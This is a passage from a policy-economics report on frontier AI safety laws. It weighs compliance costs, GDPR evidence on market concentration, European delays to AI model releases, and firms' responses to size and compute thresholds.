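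The founder pays an upfront cost whether or not the company succeeds. A bill of $100,000 before launch would therefore reduce this start-up's value by the full $100,000, more than twice as much as the threshold law does at $1.5 million a year. A young laboratory would face such a cost if its investors asked it to meet the full requirements early.

The objection has more force when it concerns future laws. If investors see a one-in-five chance that compliance will cost $50 million a year by the time the company reaches the threshold, and otherwise expect $1.5 million, the average is $11.2 million a year. That reduces the start-up's expected value by 2.2 per cent, and nearly all of the reduction comes from a law that has not been passed. A law that could block the release of a model, as SB 1047 would have done, might cost much more, because it puts the $2.5 billion itself at risk. Investors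 may also reasonably fear that a legislature will lower the threshold, which would impose the duties earlier, on companies with less revenue to pay for them.

### Investment since the first AI laws

No published study isolates the effect of a threshold law on AI funding or on the number of new AI companies. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois do not begin until 2027. Few companies are near the thresholds, so economists would have a very small sample. They would also be unable to detect a loss of 0.3 per cent in a market this unusual, in which AI companies were attracting nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025).

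The evidence on the EU's AI Act is mixed, and the Act is much broader than laws that bind only a few large developers. AI start-up formation in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but approvals of AI medical devices did not change significantly. The start-up data run only to 2023, and negotiators did not agree on the Act's compute threshold for models until December of that year, so any deterrent effect in those data came from the proposal's other rules or from uncertainty about the final law. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also set off a surge of investment centred on American companies, which would widen the gap regardless of EU policy.

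Vestbee reports that more than thirty founders and venture investors signed an open letter in 2025 arguing that the Act would discourage investment. The signatories know their own intentions better than an economist does, but they also wanted to change the law, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to investing less.

Regulation can also attract investors. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups with firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and found that the EU's rules for crypto-assets raised quarterly venture funding by 7 to 9 per cent. Late-stage funding rose by 14 to 17 per cent, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. One plausible reason is that a crypto company authorised in one member state can operate throughout the EU, which gives investors something in return for the cost of compliance. SB 53 offers developers no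 such licence, so any comparable benefit would have to come from greater certainty about what the state expects of them.

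## Market concentration

A law can move customers from small suppliers to large ones without putting any company out of business. Several years before the GDPR applied, economists predicted that privacy law would have this effect, and they later measured it among the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and other technology. This is the GDPR evidence most relevant to the claim that AI safety laws will entrench the leading developers.

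### Why a consent rule can favour broad firms

*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) models a market with a general firm and a specialist that is considering entry. The general firm, such as a large news site, meets all of a user's needs at moderate quality. The specialist, perhaps a celebrity gossip site, meets only some of them, but at higher quality. Both firms earn more from a user whose data they can use, for example because targeted advertisements sell for more.

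Without a consent rule, both firms use the data. With one, the user has to spend some effort, d, on each firm that asks for consent, whether it offers one service or fifty. The user agrees only if the firm adds more than d to what the other firm already provides:

Specialist obtains consent if s × (q_H − q_L) > d

General firm obtains consent if (1 − s) × q_L > d

The specialist adds only better quality within its niche, because the user could get an adequate version of its product from the general firm. The general firm adds everything outside that niche.

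Suppose the niche is a fifth of the user's needs, and quality is 10 at the specialist and 6 at the general firm. The specialist then adds 0.8 and the general firm 4.8. If d is 1, the user consents to the general firm and refuses the specialist. Suppose meeting all of a user's needs earns €10 with data and €5 without. The specialist meets a fifth of them, so it would earn €2 with data and €1 without. If entry costs €1.50 per user, the specialist would have entered before the rule but now stays out. The general firm keeps the whole market and earns €10 per user instead of €8.

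Large firms gain in this model even though users trust them no more than small ones. But if the niche is wide enough or the specialist good enough, the general firm may instead fail to get consent. A specialist that charges for its service can also cut its price to make up for the effort of consenting, which a free website cannot do. Campbell and colleagues therefore expected the harm to competition to be worst on the advertising-funded internet. They also noted that standard consent forms would reduce d and therefore the general firm's advantage.

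### What happened to websites' suppliers

When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts the servers of the site's outside technology suppliers, so researchers can see which suppliers the site uses. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them look like a visitor in France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15 per cent.

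The study used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to test whether large suppliers lost less than small ones. The index is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, in percent. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000 (10 × 10²), and a monopoly gives 10,000 (100²). A supplier's market share here is its share of all links between websites and suppliers.

| Type of supplier | Index before | Index one week after | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
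|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The overall rise in concentration had disappeared within about six months, although part of it remained in advertising. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), keeps these main results. Google and Facebook account for the initial rise, since the index fell by 6.2 per cent when they were excluded. Both companies still lost websites. Facebook's technology was on 49.8 per cent of the sites before the GDPR and 45 per cent a week later, but smaller suppliers lost proportionally more.

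The study has no comparison group, because sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. It therefore relies on timing to attribute the changes to the GDPR. Timing is good evidence for the first week, because three quarters of the fall in suppliers came within days of the deadline. It is weaker evidence for December, because the market had changed in other ways by then. Only a third of the links that sites had cut were restored by December, and most of the recovery came from sites adding suppliers they had not used before.

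Weak enforcement may also explain the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites cut suppliers and concentration rose when the industry revised its consent standard in autumn 2020, and again when the French regulator set a deadline in spring 2021. A strictly enforced GDPR might have had a more lasting effect.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR applied to six months after. They also found that concentration rose, but by only 1.68 per cent. Their concentration index starts at 951, far above Johnson and colleagues' 146, because they treat Google as one company, while Johnson and colleagues count its products separately. Google's 29.7 per cent share accounts for about 881 of the 951 points. After the GDPR, its share rose by 0.3 percentage points,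 while the number of requests websites sent it fell by about 2.4 per cent.

The two studies differ partly because they collected data from different places. Peukert and colleagues used a crawler in California, and the GDPR did not legally apply to 62 per cent of their websites. The scan from France is a better guide to what European visitors encountered, but Peukert and colleagues' longer record makes it easier to separate the law's effect from earlier trends. Both studies provide evidence of a shift towards Google, but its size is uncertain. Neither measured prices or profits, so they don't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

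### Consent and the people who opt out

Johnson and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by 25 points in 2018 both on sites with a consent tool and on sites without one. If the effort of giving consent had driven this rise, concentration should have risen more on sites with the tool, so consent requests explain little of the change.

That result does not refute the model by Campbell and colleagues, because most sites barely asked for consent. They assumed visitors agreed unless the visitors objected, and many loaded trackers before visitors answered. In a survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none listed its suppliers on the opening screen. Visitors rarely chose between a familiar company and an unfamiliar one, so the model's cost d was close to zero.

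Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that tracks consumers for online travel businesses to study how opting out affects the remaining data. The number of consumers the company observed fell by about 12.5 per cent after the GDPR, but those who remained were worth more to advertisers. The likely reason, according to Martin and von Grafenstein, is that people who had been using privacy tools to confuse trackers could now refuse tracking. Someone who deletes cookies every day looks like seven people in a week. Once that person opts out, the false visitors disappear from the data, and advertisers can predict the behaviour of the others more accurately.

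A count of lost consumers therefore overstates the tracking company's loss. But only firms that still collect data receive the gain, so a small supplier that a website has dropped gets none of it. The study covers one company, so it cannot show whether large firms benefited more from this than small ones.

State laws on frontier AI do not require developers to obtain consent from users, so they do not give large developers the advantage that large firms gained from the GDPR's consent requirement. The nearest equivalent is the rule in the EU's AI Act that developers must respect publishers' refusals to let their work be used for training. That rule also applies to small developers, which can less easily pay for licences from publishers that refuse, so it could favour the leaders as the GDPR did.

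### Suppliers that seem legally safe

Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for its supplier's violation, and a user can sue the website for damages. A site owner who cannot judge whether a small analytics company follows the law has reason to prefer a company with a large legal department.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. According to Johnson and colleagues, sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and then dropped one of them kept Google in 98.9 per cent of cases. In social media, sites facing the same choice kept Facebook in 87.2 per cent of cases. Concentration also rose by 19.3 per cent among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by only 5.6 per cent among the rest, as one would expect if legal caution were the cause.

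But Google and Facebook may have had better products. In 2018, neither had adopted the industry's standard for passing on users' consent choices, so a site that used them had to send each company a separate signal. Sites kept them despite the extra work, which suggests that they cared at least as much about advertising revenue as about easy compliance.

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws give customers no comparable reason to avoid small developers. A hospital that buys a model from a developer with no safety framework does not break the law, even if the developer was required to publish one. Under the EU's AI Act, however, businesses that build high-risk systems have their own duties and need technical information from the model's provider to meet them. They may therefore prefer a provider with thorough documentation, which is more likely to be a large one.

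### Data that stay inside one company

Under the GDPR, a website that sends personal data to another firm has to tell its users and may share liability for what that firm does with the data, while a company that keeps the data in-house can manage the risk with a single consent system. This gave a relative cost advantage to companies like Google, which offers advertising, analytics, video and hosting together.

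The changes in Google's market share fit this account. Peukert and colleagues found that its share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 points in advertising, both of which depend on personal data. It fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players and 0.4 points in content delivery. Google could also have gained in analytics because customers thought it was legally safer, so these figures are consistent with both explanations.

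A study of California's privacy law tests the advantage of in-house data more directly, and in an AI market. Martin and von Grafenstein report that when the law restricted trade in data, companies selling voice-based AI products invested more, and improved more in customer satisfaction and financial performance, if they had large data stores of their own. An AI law that restricted the sale of training data could have the same effect.

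The state laws on frontier AI contain no such restriction. A large company might still save money by doing its safety testing with its own staff and computers, but Illinois requires the annual audit to be independent, so the company cannot assign it to a subsidiary.

### Costs that fall on the leaders

The direct costs of a threshold law also fall on different companies than the GDPR's did. The smallest suppliers bore the highest GDPR costs relative to their revenue. Under SB 53, the leading developers bear the direct costs, and developers that train only smaller models have none.

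This reversal does little to help small developers catch up. Suppose a leader with $60 billion in revenue spends $1.5 million a year on compliance, about the highest published estimate for one model. That is 0.0025 per cent of its revenue, far too little to make it lose customers. It would also have no reason to raise its prices, because most of the estimated cost does not grow with the number of customers it serves. Direct costs will therefore probably leave concentration almost unchanged. The investor David Sacks argues that a low compute threshold protects incumbents, but his argument concerns laws that also bind smaller developers.

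Three indirect effects could still favour the leaders.

### Compliance as a mark of trust

A bank or government department buying AI may start asking every supplier for a published safety framework or an independent audit. Large frontier developers will already have them. An exempt developer would have to produce them or lose the contract, so buyers would in effect remove its exemption.

The harm would depend on how much buyers demanded. For a developer with $20 million in revenue, a $28,000 framework would cost 0.14 per cent of revenue, while a full $1.5 million programme would cost 7.5 per cent. The higher percentage is comparable to the burden on very small firms in the earlier GDPR example.

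Websites provide some evidence that a law can change behaviour outside its legal reach. Peukert and colleagues found that sites based outside the EU, with audiences outside the EU, cut their contacts with external suppliers by 2.2 per cent immediately after the GDPR began to apply, compared with 7.6 per cent for European sites with European audiences. Some companies outside the EU probably found it cheaper to run one version of their site than two, and others may have expected similar laws at home. The effect on these sites was small, though, and by November they had more contacts with suppliers than before the GDPR applied.

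An exempt AI developer does not have the same reason to comply, because it has no covered product to keep consistent with its others. Pressure would have to come from its customers or investors. But customers may care more about what a model can do than about compliance, just as websites kept using Google and Facebook despite the extra work. A framework that the developer wrote for itself also gives a buyer less information than an audit, so Illinois's audit requirement is more likely to produce a mark of compliance.

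### Influence over standards

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and of accepted industry practice. The companies with the most experience of testing frontier models are well placed to define that practice. If accepted practice comes to include methods that require hundreds of specialists or vast computing power, compliance will be expensive for the next company to cross the threshold.

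The advertising industry set its own norms in a similar way. While regulators held back in 2018, websites and their suppliers largely decided what GDPR compliance meant in practice. But Google gained market share that year without joining the industry's consent standard, so it did not need to control a standard to benefit.

Standards can also help challengers. In the model by Campbell and colleagues, standard consent forms would help specialists by making it easier for users to consent. A standard format for safety frameworks could save a new developer much of the work of writing one. The leaders' frameworks are public, so a newcomer can copy their structure for free. The effect on challengers depends on whether a standard specifies the result a developer has to achieve or the leaders' own method of achieving it.

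### The smallest company above the threshold

Fixed compliance costs still favour the larger developers within the regulated group. The table shows the share of revenue a covered developer would spend on compliance at three levels of annual cost, assuming all of the cost is fixed.

| Annual compliance cost | $600 million in revenue | $6 billion | $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 0.25% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
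| $10 million | 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| $50 million | 8.3% | 0.83% | 0.083% |

In each row, the cost as a share of revenue is a hundred times higher for the smallest company than for the largest, because the cost is fixed. At $1.5 million, the difference is about 0.25% of revenue, which would hardly affect competition. At $50 million, it would seriously handicap a company that has grown large enough to challenge the leaders. No published estimate is close to that figure, but it would become more plausible if several states added audits, security requirements and administrative charges.

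The administrative charges in New York and Illinois would widen the gap if the states divided them equally among companies. If five companies split a $10 million bill, each would pay $2 million, which is a third of one per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the table and a negligible share for the largest.

Some small developers covered by the laws will have wealthy parent companies, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. Others will have investors who can cover the cost of compliance. The most exposed company is an independent developer with revenue just above $500 million, little cash and no safety programme yet.

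### Predictions that data could test

These effects would harm different companies or appear at different times. If buyers treat compliance as a mark of trust, exempt developers should lose business customers but keep ordinary consumers, who don't ask suppliers about compliance. If fixed costs matter, the smallest covered developers should lose market share to the largest, while exempt developers keep theirs. If the costs come from standards, they should jump when a standard changes, even if the statute does not.

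Researchers cannot repeat the website scans, because a business's own servers usually send its requests to an AI developer, and outsiders cannot observe that traffic. They could instead use records of corporate spending, or usage data from services that pass customers' requests to many developers' models. As in the comparison of Google with its competitors, they could look at businesses that bought from both a covered and an exempt developer and then dropped one, and count how often those businesses kept the covered developer.

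Public tenders would show whether buyers had begun to demand compliance from exempt developers. A researcher could count the tenders in which buyers ask for a safety framework or an audit, and check who wins them. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, so a rise in requests for audits soon afterwards would suggest that the law was the cause.

The effect of fixed costs will be harder to test, because perhaps ten companies are too few for the statistical methods used to study the GDPR. The registers in New York and Illinois will list the companies that have filed as large frontier developers, and the states' charges will show part of what each one pays. Researchers would have to examine each company's accounts to find out what it spent and what it gave up.

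Researchers studying how the New York and Illinois laws affect market concentration should start collecting data before the laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR, so they could not measure earlier trends from their own data. They kept scanning until December, which allowed them to find that an initial 17 per cent rise in concentration had disappeared. AI developers can also gain or lose customers quickly when one of them releases a better model, so a study would need to cover several releases both before and after the laws take effect.

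## Models delayed or withheld by large developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI can all afford to comply with the GDPR, yet each has released AI products in Europe late or not at all, because some rules restrict the product itself. A company that doesn't know whether it may train a model on Europeans' photographs can't find out by hiring more compliance staff. It can release the model and risk an order to stop, wait for regulators to decide, or stay out of the market.

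Size can make a company more cautious. Under the GDPR, a company with $100 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of up to $4 billion, however little its new product earns in Europe. If the product would earn $100 million there in its first year, the expected loss from a one-in-40 chance of the maximum fine would equal those earnings.

In the earlier formula for total cost, F/R + v + l, sales lost to a delay are part of l:

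l = share of revenue that depends on the delayed model × days of delay / 365

A developer that would earn a fifth of its revenue from European customers of a new model would lose 3.9 per cent of a year's revenue if the model reached them 71 days late. That is about $19 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $1.9 billion for one with $50 billion. The highest published compliance estimate, $1.5 million per model, is 0.3 per cent of the smaller company's revenue and 0.003 per cent of the larger one's. The loss from delay would be lower if customers kept paying for an older model, but its share of revenue would not fall as the company grew.

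### A count of 375 releases

The broadest evidence on such delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

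The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7 per cent in the UK (about 26). The total is close to the 68 cases whose causes the study examines, so a model held back in both places probably counts twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

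Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to release, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Developers had more trouble releasing models that handle images, audio or live video than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

The EU and the UK have broadly the same data protection law, so its wording cannot easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, also blames implementation, noting that the UK quickly decided Meta could train on its own users' data. This suggests regulators could prevent some delays by deciding sooner, without changing the law.

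Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The overall EU rate was 11 per cent, so the combined rate for the other three companies must have been lower. The overall rate therefore overstates how often a typical large developer held back a model.

Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the study found no publicly released model that was late or missing in either market. GovAI suggests this was because regulators had clarified the rules and the companies had grown from research organisations into commercial ones with experienced compliance teams. The second explanation is less encouraging for newcomers, who would still have to build such teams.

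The count gives a minor model the same weight as a leading one. Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The UK never had to wait, and the EU waited once, for 71 days, or about 2.4 per cent of the eight years studied, to get the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company's API, which lets other software use its models, was available in 159 countries. European developers could use Opus through the API as soon as American developers could. The public in the EU had to wait until 14 May for the web application, unless they used a VPN to disguise their location, as The Decoder describes.

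The delay affected Anthropic's whole consumer service, not just Opus. The free chatbot, the iPhone app and a plan for business teams all became available in the EU at the same time. A spokesperson quoted by Davies (2024), in *OpenAI rival Anthropic launches chatbot Claude in Europe*, said the region was "well-positioned to harness the benefits of AI" and described Claude's protections against bias and political misuse, but did not explain the delay.

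The evidence that the GDPR delayed Claude's European launch is circumstantial. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* cites media reports that attributed the delay to stricter data protection rules. According to Data Center Knowledge's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Brings Claude Chatbot to Europe*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its cloud partners, Amazon and Google, would help it meet the EU's tighter restrictions on data use. Anthropic made its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for European users' data when the service launched.

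The GDPR would also explain why the API came before the chatbot. A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually has to establish a legal basis for processing users' data, provide a privacy notice and handle users' requests about their data. When another business builds a service on the API, that business usually takes on most of these duties towards its own customers. If this was the reason, part of the delay was the time Anthropic needed for ordinary compliance work that an established company such as Google had already done.

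### Meta's multimodal Llama model

Meta had far more money than Anthropic and long experience with European regulators. In July 2024 it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which handles video, audio and images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and planned to withhold later multimodal models too. European companies would not be able to use these models despite their open licence, and companies elsewhere might not be able to offer products built on them in Europe.

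The dispute concerned Meta's plan, announced in May, to train models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. Meta said it had sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications explaining how to opt out, and that it had briefed regulators months earlier and received little feedback. In June, regulators ordered it to pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions. Meta could afford as many lawyers as it needed to answer them, but it still had to wait for a decision. It resumed training on European data in 2025.

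Meta's explanation leaves some doubt about why it withheld the model. The GDPR covers training on Europeans' posts wherever the model is later released, so withholding it from the EU would not have made unlawful training lawful. Meta also planned to release a larger text-only model in the EU. It may have thought images and audio carried more legal risk, which would fit GovAI's findings, or it may have wanted to pressure regulators. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to make a political point. Meta gave its Llama models away, so withholding one cost it little in direct sales.

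Meta planned to release the model in the UK, where the law was nearly identical but Meta saw less uncertainty. Concern about enforcement could explain that plan, but so could a wish to reward a cooperative regulator.

### How far to trust the attributions

This doubt also affects GovAI's finding that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, because the researchers had to infer the causes from public sources. A company has reason to blame regulation if it wants the rules relaxed or its product isn't ready. It may also cite technical problems to hide its legal worries. The finding could therefore overstate or understate the role of regulation, but overstatement is more likely because companies such as Meta have complained publicly about regulation.

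The study shows that rich companies hold back models, but it includes no small developers, so it doesn't show whether they do so more or less often. A count of model releases can also miss products built on those models. For example, Google launched AI-written summaries in its American search results in May 2024, and CEPA's staff later found that the same search in Brussels still returned only links.

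### When a law for large companies restricts the product

A law that applies only to very large companies can still keep a product off the market. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on a handful of the largest digital platforms, such as making some of their features work with competitors' products. In June 2026 Apple held back its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU without giving a release date. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple said regulators had rejected every proposal it made for complying with the DMA. Apple has an interest in that dispute, but it is so rich that the cost of paperwork cannot explain its decision.

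The US government stopped two of Anthropic's models much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company, on national security grounds, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it still supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

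The Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security problems and fix them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use. Those commitments resemble the overhead that safety laws impose, and they probably cost Anthropic much less than the weeks its models were offline. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

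### Which duties can hold up a release

The kind of duty a law imposes is therefore a better guide to whether it will delay a product than the size of the company it covers. Disclosure and reporting add overhead, while a power to block or recall a model, or to require approval, can delay a developer of any size.

| Duty or power | Where it applies | Can it hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and transparency reports | California, New York, Illinois | Only until the documents are ready |
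| Incident reports and regular risk summaries | California, New York, Illinois | No |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | Only until the developer files it |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois | No, since release does not depend on the result |
| Following the developer's own framework | California, New York, Illinois | Yes, if the framework tells the developer to wait |
| Technical documentation and summary of training content | EU AI Act, all general-purpose models with limited exceptions | Only until the documents are ready |
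| Reducing systemic risk | EU AI Act, upper tier | Yes, if the remaining risk is too high |
| Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU AI Act | Yes |
| Legal basis for using personal data, and orders to stop using them | GDPR | Yes |
| Export licence | US export controls | Yes |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | SB 1047 (vetoed) | It would have |

The duty to follow a framework is the hardest to classify. A developer may promise in its framework not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards pass certain tests. The developer writes that rule itself, and California's SB 53 only adds a penalty for breaking it. The maximum penalty for one violation is small, about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue even for the smallest company that can face it. A developer that delays a model under its framework probably has other reasons, such as its reputation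 or the model's danger.

The EU's experience with training summaries suggests that disclosure duties rarely keep models off the market. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that some providers had published summaries that were vague or hard to find. Google, for instance, used one document for a family of models that differed significantly. The duty applies to models on the EU market, so the providers with missing summaries were apparently still offering their models there.

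A licensing system would have been different because every covered release would have depended on how quickly officials worked, and a well-funded developer could have waited as long as a poor one. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

### Delays under the new AI laws

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a model. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) lists the Act as the law cited in an earlier delay, when OpenAI held back a product in the EU.

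*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Answering questions is overhead, but an order to restrict or withdraw a model would limit the product itself. Keeping a model off the market may not free a developer from the Act. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies use only internally.

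A comparison like GovAI's, which measures European releases against American ones, would be a poor way to find delays caused by SB 53 or, once it takes effect, the amended RAISE Act. If a state law delayed a model's release in the United States, Europe would appear less far behind. Researchers would need to know when each model was ready for release and why the developer waited, which companies seldom disclose.

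## Size thresholds: firms that stay below them and firms that grow into them

A size threshold spares small firms the cost of a law, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. If the threshold never moves, firms that the legislature meant to exempt can cross it through ordinary growth. Labour and securities laws have had size thresholds for decades, so economists have been able to measure how firms respond to them.

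### Firms that stop short

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must set up a works council, share profits with their staff and draw up a formal plan before large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found, in records for 1995 to 2007, far more firms just below 50 employees than just above.

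Economists call such a cluster bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold, and use the curve to estimate how many firms would be near it without the law:

Excess firms = firms observed just below the threshold − firms the curve predicts there

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees, but there are actually 1,300. About 300 firms have probably stayed below 50 employees to avoid the law's duties, and there should be fewer firms than predicted just above 50. The growth these firms give up indicates what the law would cost them. If one of them could have grown to 53 employees and earned another €40,000 a year, it must expect the duties to cost at least €40,000 a year.

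Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. This is probably because the duties made larger firms hire less, which held down wages, and exempt firms could hire at those wages without being subject to the duties. Under the GDPR, which exempts almost nobody, small firms lost the most.

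A size threshold can benefit small firms but harm the economy. In the 2023 paper *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of French firms that innovate drops sharply just below the regulatory threshold of 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than other firms when demand for their products rose. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the threshold reduced French innovation by 5.7 per cent.

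The threshold discouraged small improvements more than radical inventions. A firm with 48 employees gains little from a minor improvement if using it means hiring three people and crossing the threshold. A breakthrough that takes the firm to 200 employees earns far more than the duties cost.

Some of the bunching may be due to misreporting. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy and colleagues compared different official records of French firms' headcounts and argued that many firms reporting 49 employees actually had more. Those firms avoided the law without giving up any growth, so a cost estimate based on their reported size would be misleading.

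The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002, requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold, was below $75 million. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009), Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported that some of these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and disclosed more bad news, all of which keep a company's market value down.

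Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu used bunching at several such thresholds to estimate the cost of American disclosure and governance rules. Their 2024 paper, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, put this cost at 4.1 per cent of market value for the median listed company, but regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

### Why AI developers have less reason to hold back

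An AI developer gains by staying just below a threshold only if the duties above it would cost more than the growth is worth. Suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, and crossing the states' $500 million revenue line costs it $1.5 million a year, about the highest published estimate for one model. Another $7.5 million in sales would cover that cost, so only a company whose sales would otherwise be between $500 million and $507.5 million does better by holding back. If the duties cost $50 million a year, that range would extend to $750 million, and developers within it could seriously consider staying below the line.

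Fast growth also makes it hard to stay just below a revenue threshold. A French engineering firm can stay at 49 employees for ten years, but a developer whose revenue doubles every year goes from $490 million to $500 million in about 11 days. Turning customers away to stay under the threshold would alarm its investors.

A compute threshold is easier to avoid deliberately, because a developer decides how large a training run will be before starting it. But a developer can't stay below the threshold for long and remain competitive at the frontier, where the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year. It also can't go back after crossing the threshold, because training one model above it is enough to make it a frontier developer under SB 53. A French firm, by contrast, can shrink back to 49 employees.

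The better way to stay below a compute threshold is to get more capability from fewer training operations. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model use more computing power on each answer, which doesn't count as training. This resembles a French firm's use of contractors in place of employees, but more efficient training is also useful in itself.

The available data show no sign of avoidance so far, but they are poorly suited to detecting it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 operations, apparently as of mid-2025. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold for the EU's upper tier, where a developer trying to avoid the law would not stop. But the EU's duties for these models began only in August 2025. Many of the estimates are also based on test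 scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and so can't show whether a run stopped just short of the threshold or crossed it.

### What it costs to reach a compute line

A developer that rents its chips can work out the cost of a training run as follows:

Cost = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × 3,600) × hourly rent per chip

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations then takes 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes ten times as many chip-hours and costs about $139 million.

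The result depends on the chip and its rental price. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same precision, and roughly twice as fast again if developers train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The compute thresholds count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. The rental prices in the table are illustrative.

| Useful operations per second | Hourly rent | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
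|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $14 million | $139 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $3 | $21 million | $208 million |
| 9 × 10^14 | $4 | $12 million | $123 million |
| 1.8 × 10^15 (8-bit) | $4 | $6 million | $62 million |

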